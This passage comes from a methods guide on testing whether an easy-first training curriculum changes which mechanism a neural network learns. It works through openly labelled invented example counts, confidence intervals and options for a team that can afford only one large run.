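| The gap vanishes in the continuations | Temporary difference preserved by a low learning rate |
| The outcome follows the borrowed scaling in the swap | Effect of the optimizer |
| The interval includes both zero and differences beyond the margin, the gap is still shrinking, or many runs are unfinished | Undecided |

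The numbers in the next table are invented. They show how many of 48 networks were associative at the end of training, assuming that the positive control worked.

| Invented case | Shuffled | Mixture | Random curriculum | Easy-first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 24 | 23 | 26 | 38 |
| B | 24 | 36 | 25 | 38 |
| C | 24 | 24 | 25 | 27 |

In case A, suppose that in 19 blocks only the easy-first network is associative, and in 4 blocks only the mixture network is (p = 0.003). When the easy-first network is compared with the random-curriculum network, the counts are 18 and 6 (p = 0.02). If the gap remains after the continuations and the swap doesn't suggest that the optimizer caused it, this is a candidate mechanism effect.

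In Case B, the easy-first result is the same, but the mixture matches it. If the easy-first and mixture arms differ in 16 blocks, split 9 to 7, the 90% interval for their difference runs from −10 to +18 points, which is inside the margin. If the mixture also beats shuffled training by 18 blocks to 6, total exposure explains the shift.

In case C, disagreements of 13 and 10 give an interval from −10 to +23 points. The interval includes zero but also differences beyond the margin, so the result is undecided.

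Li and colleagues tried a length curriculum on five GPT-2 networks and saw no obvious effect. Two networks became associative and three became parity-first. With only five networks, the 95% confidence interval for the share that become associative under the curriculum runs from 5% to 85%, so the result doesn't rule out a large effect.

### When only one large run is affordable

A team that can afford only one large run can first run all five arms on small models and use the results to record predictions for the large one. At full size, it can drop the control arms, the repeated blocks, the separate tuning and the full swap, but it should keep the finishing phase, regular checkpoints and the tests for mechanism. The team can then claim only that one network trained on this curriculum ended with a particular mechanism and kept it through a stated amount of shuffled training. It can't attribute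 the mechanism to the curriculum without a comparison at that size.

How much the large run adds to the small-scale evidence depends on how common the predicted mechanism is without a curriculum. If half of shuffled networks are associative, one large associative network is very weak support. If only 2% are, and that rate also holds at the larger size, chance is an unlikely explanation.

If k shuffled runs with the same architecture, data and settings already exist, they would allow a direct test. If the curriculum run lies beyond all of them in a direction predicted in advance, the p-value is 1/(k + 1). Ten shuffled runs give a p-value of 0.09, and 19 are needed to reach 0.05.

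The team could also make two copies of the large run at one checkpoint and train them on the same 1,400 batches in different orders. For a run of 140,000 steps, this adds 2% to the compute. The comparison can show an immediate effect of order at that point in training, but not whether the effect would last.
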